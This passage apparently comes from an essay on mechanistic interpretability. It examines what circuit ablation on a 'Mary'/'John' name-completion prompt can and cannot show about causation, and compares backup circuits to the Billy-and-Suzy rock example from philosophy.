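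Researchers can reduce this risk by running the ablation on the prompt in question, which physicists can't do with a gas that has already spread. If the circuit alone still gives "Mary", that is much better evidence than a high average. It still doesn't show that the circuit's activity guaranteed the answer, because the test tried only one replacement for the activity in the rest of the network, and that replacement differed from the actual activity. It also doesn't show that the circuit was needed, because networks often contain backup parts that might have produced "Mary" without it, just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without Suzy's.

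An unusual answer is a harder test for a circuit explanation. Suppose the network completes the prompt about flowers with "John". If the circuit alone also gives "John", the explanation may lie in how its parts handled this prompt, and the account of what they normally do needs an exception. If the circuit alone gives "Mary", something outside it probably changed the answer. The circuit then explains at most why we expected "Mary", even if its average score is high.
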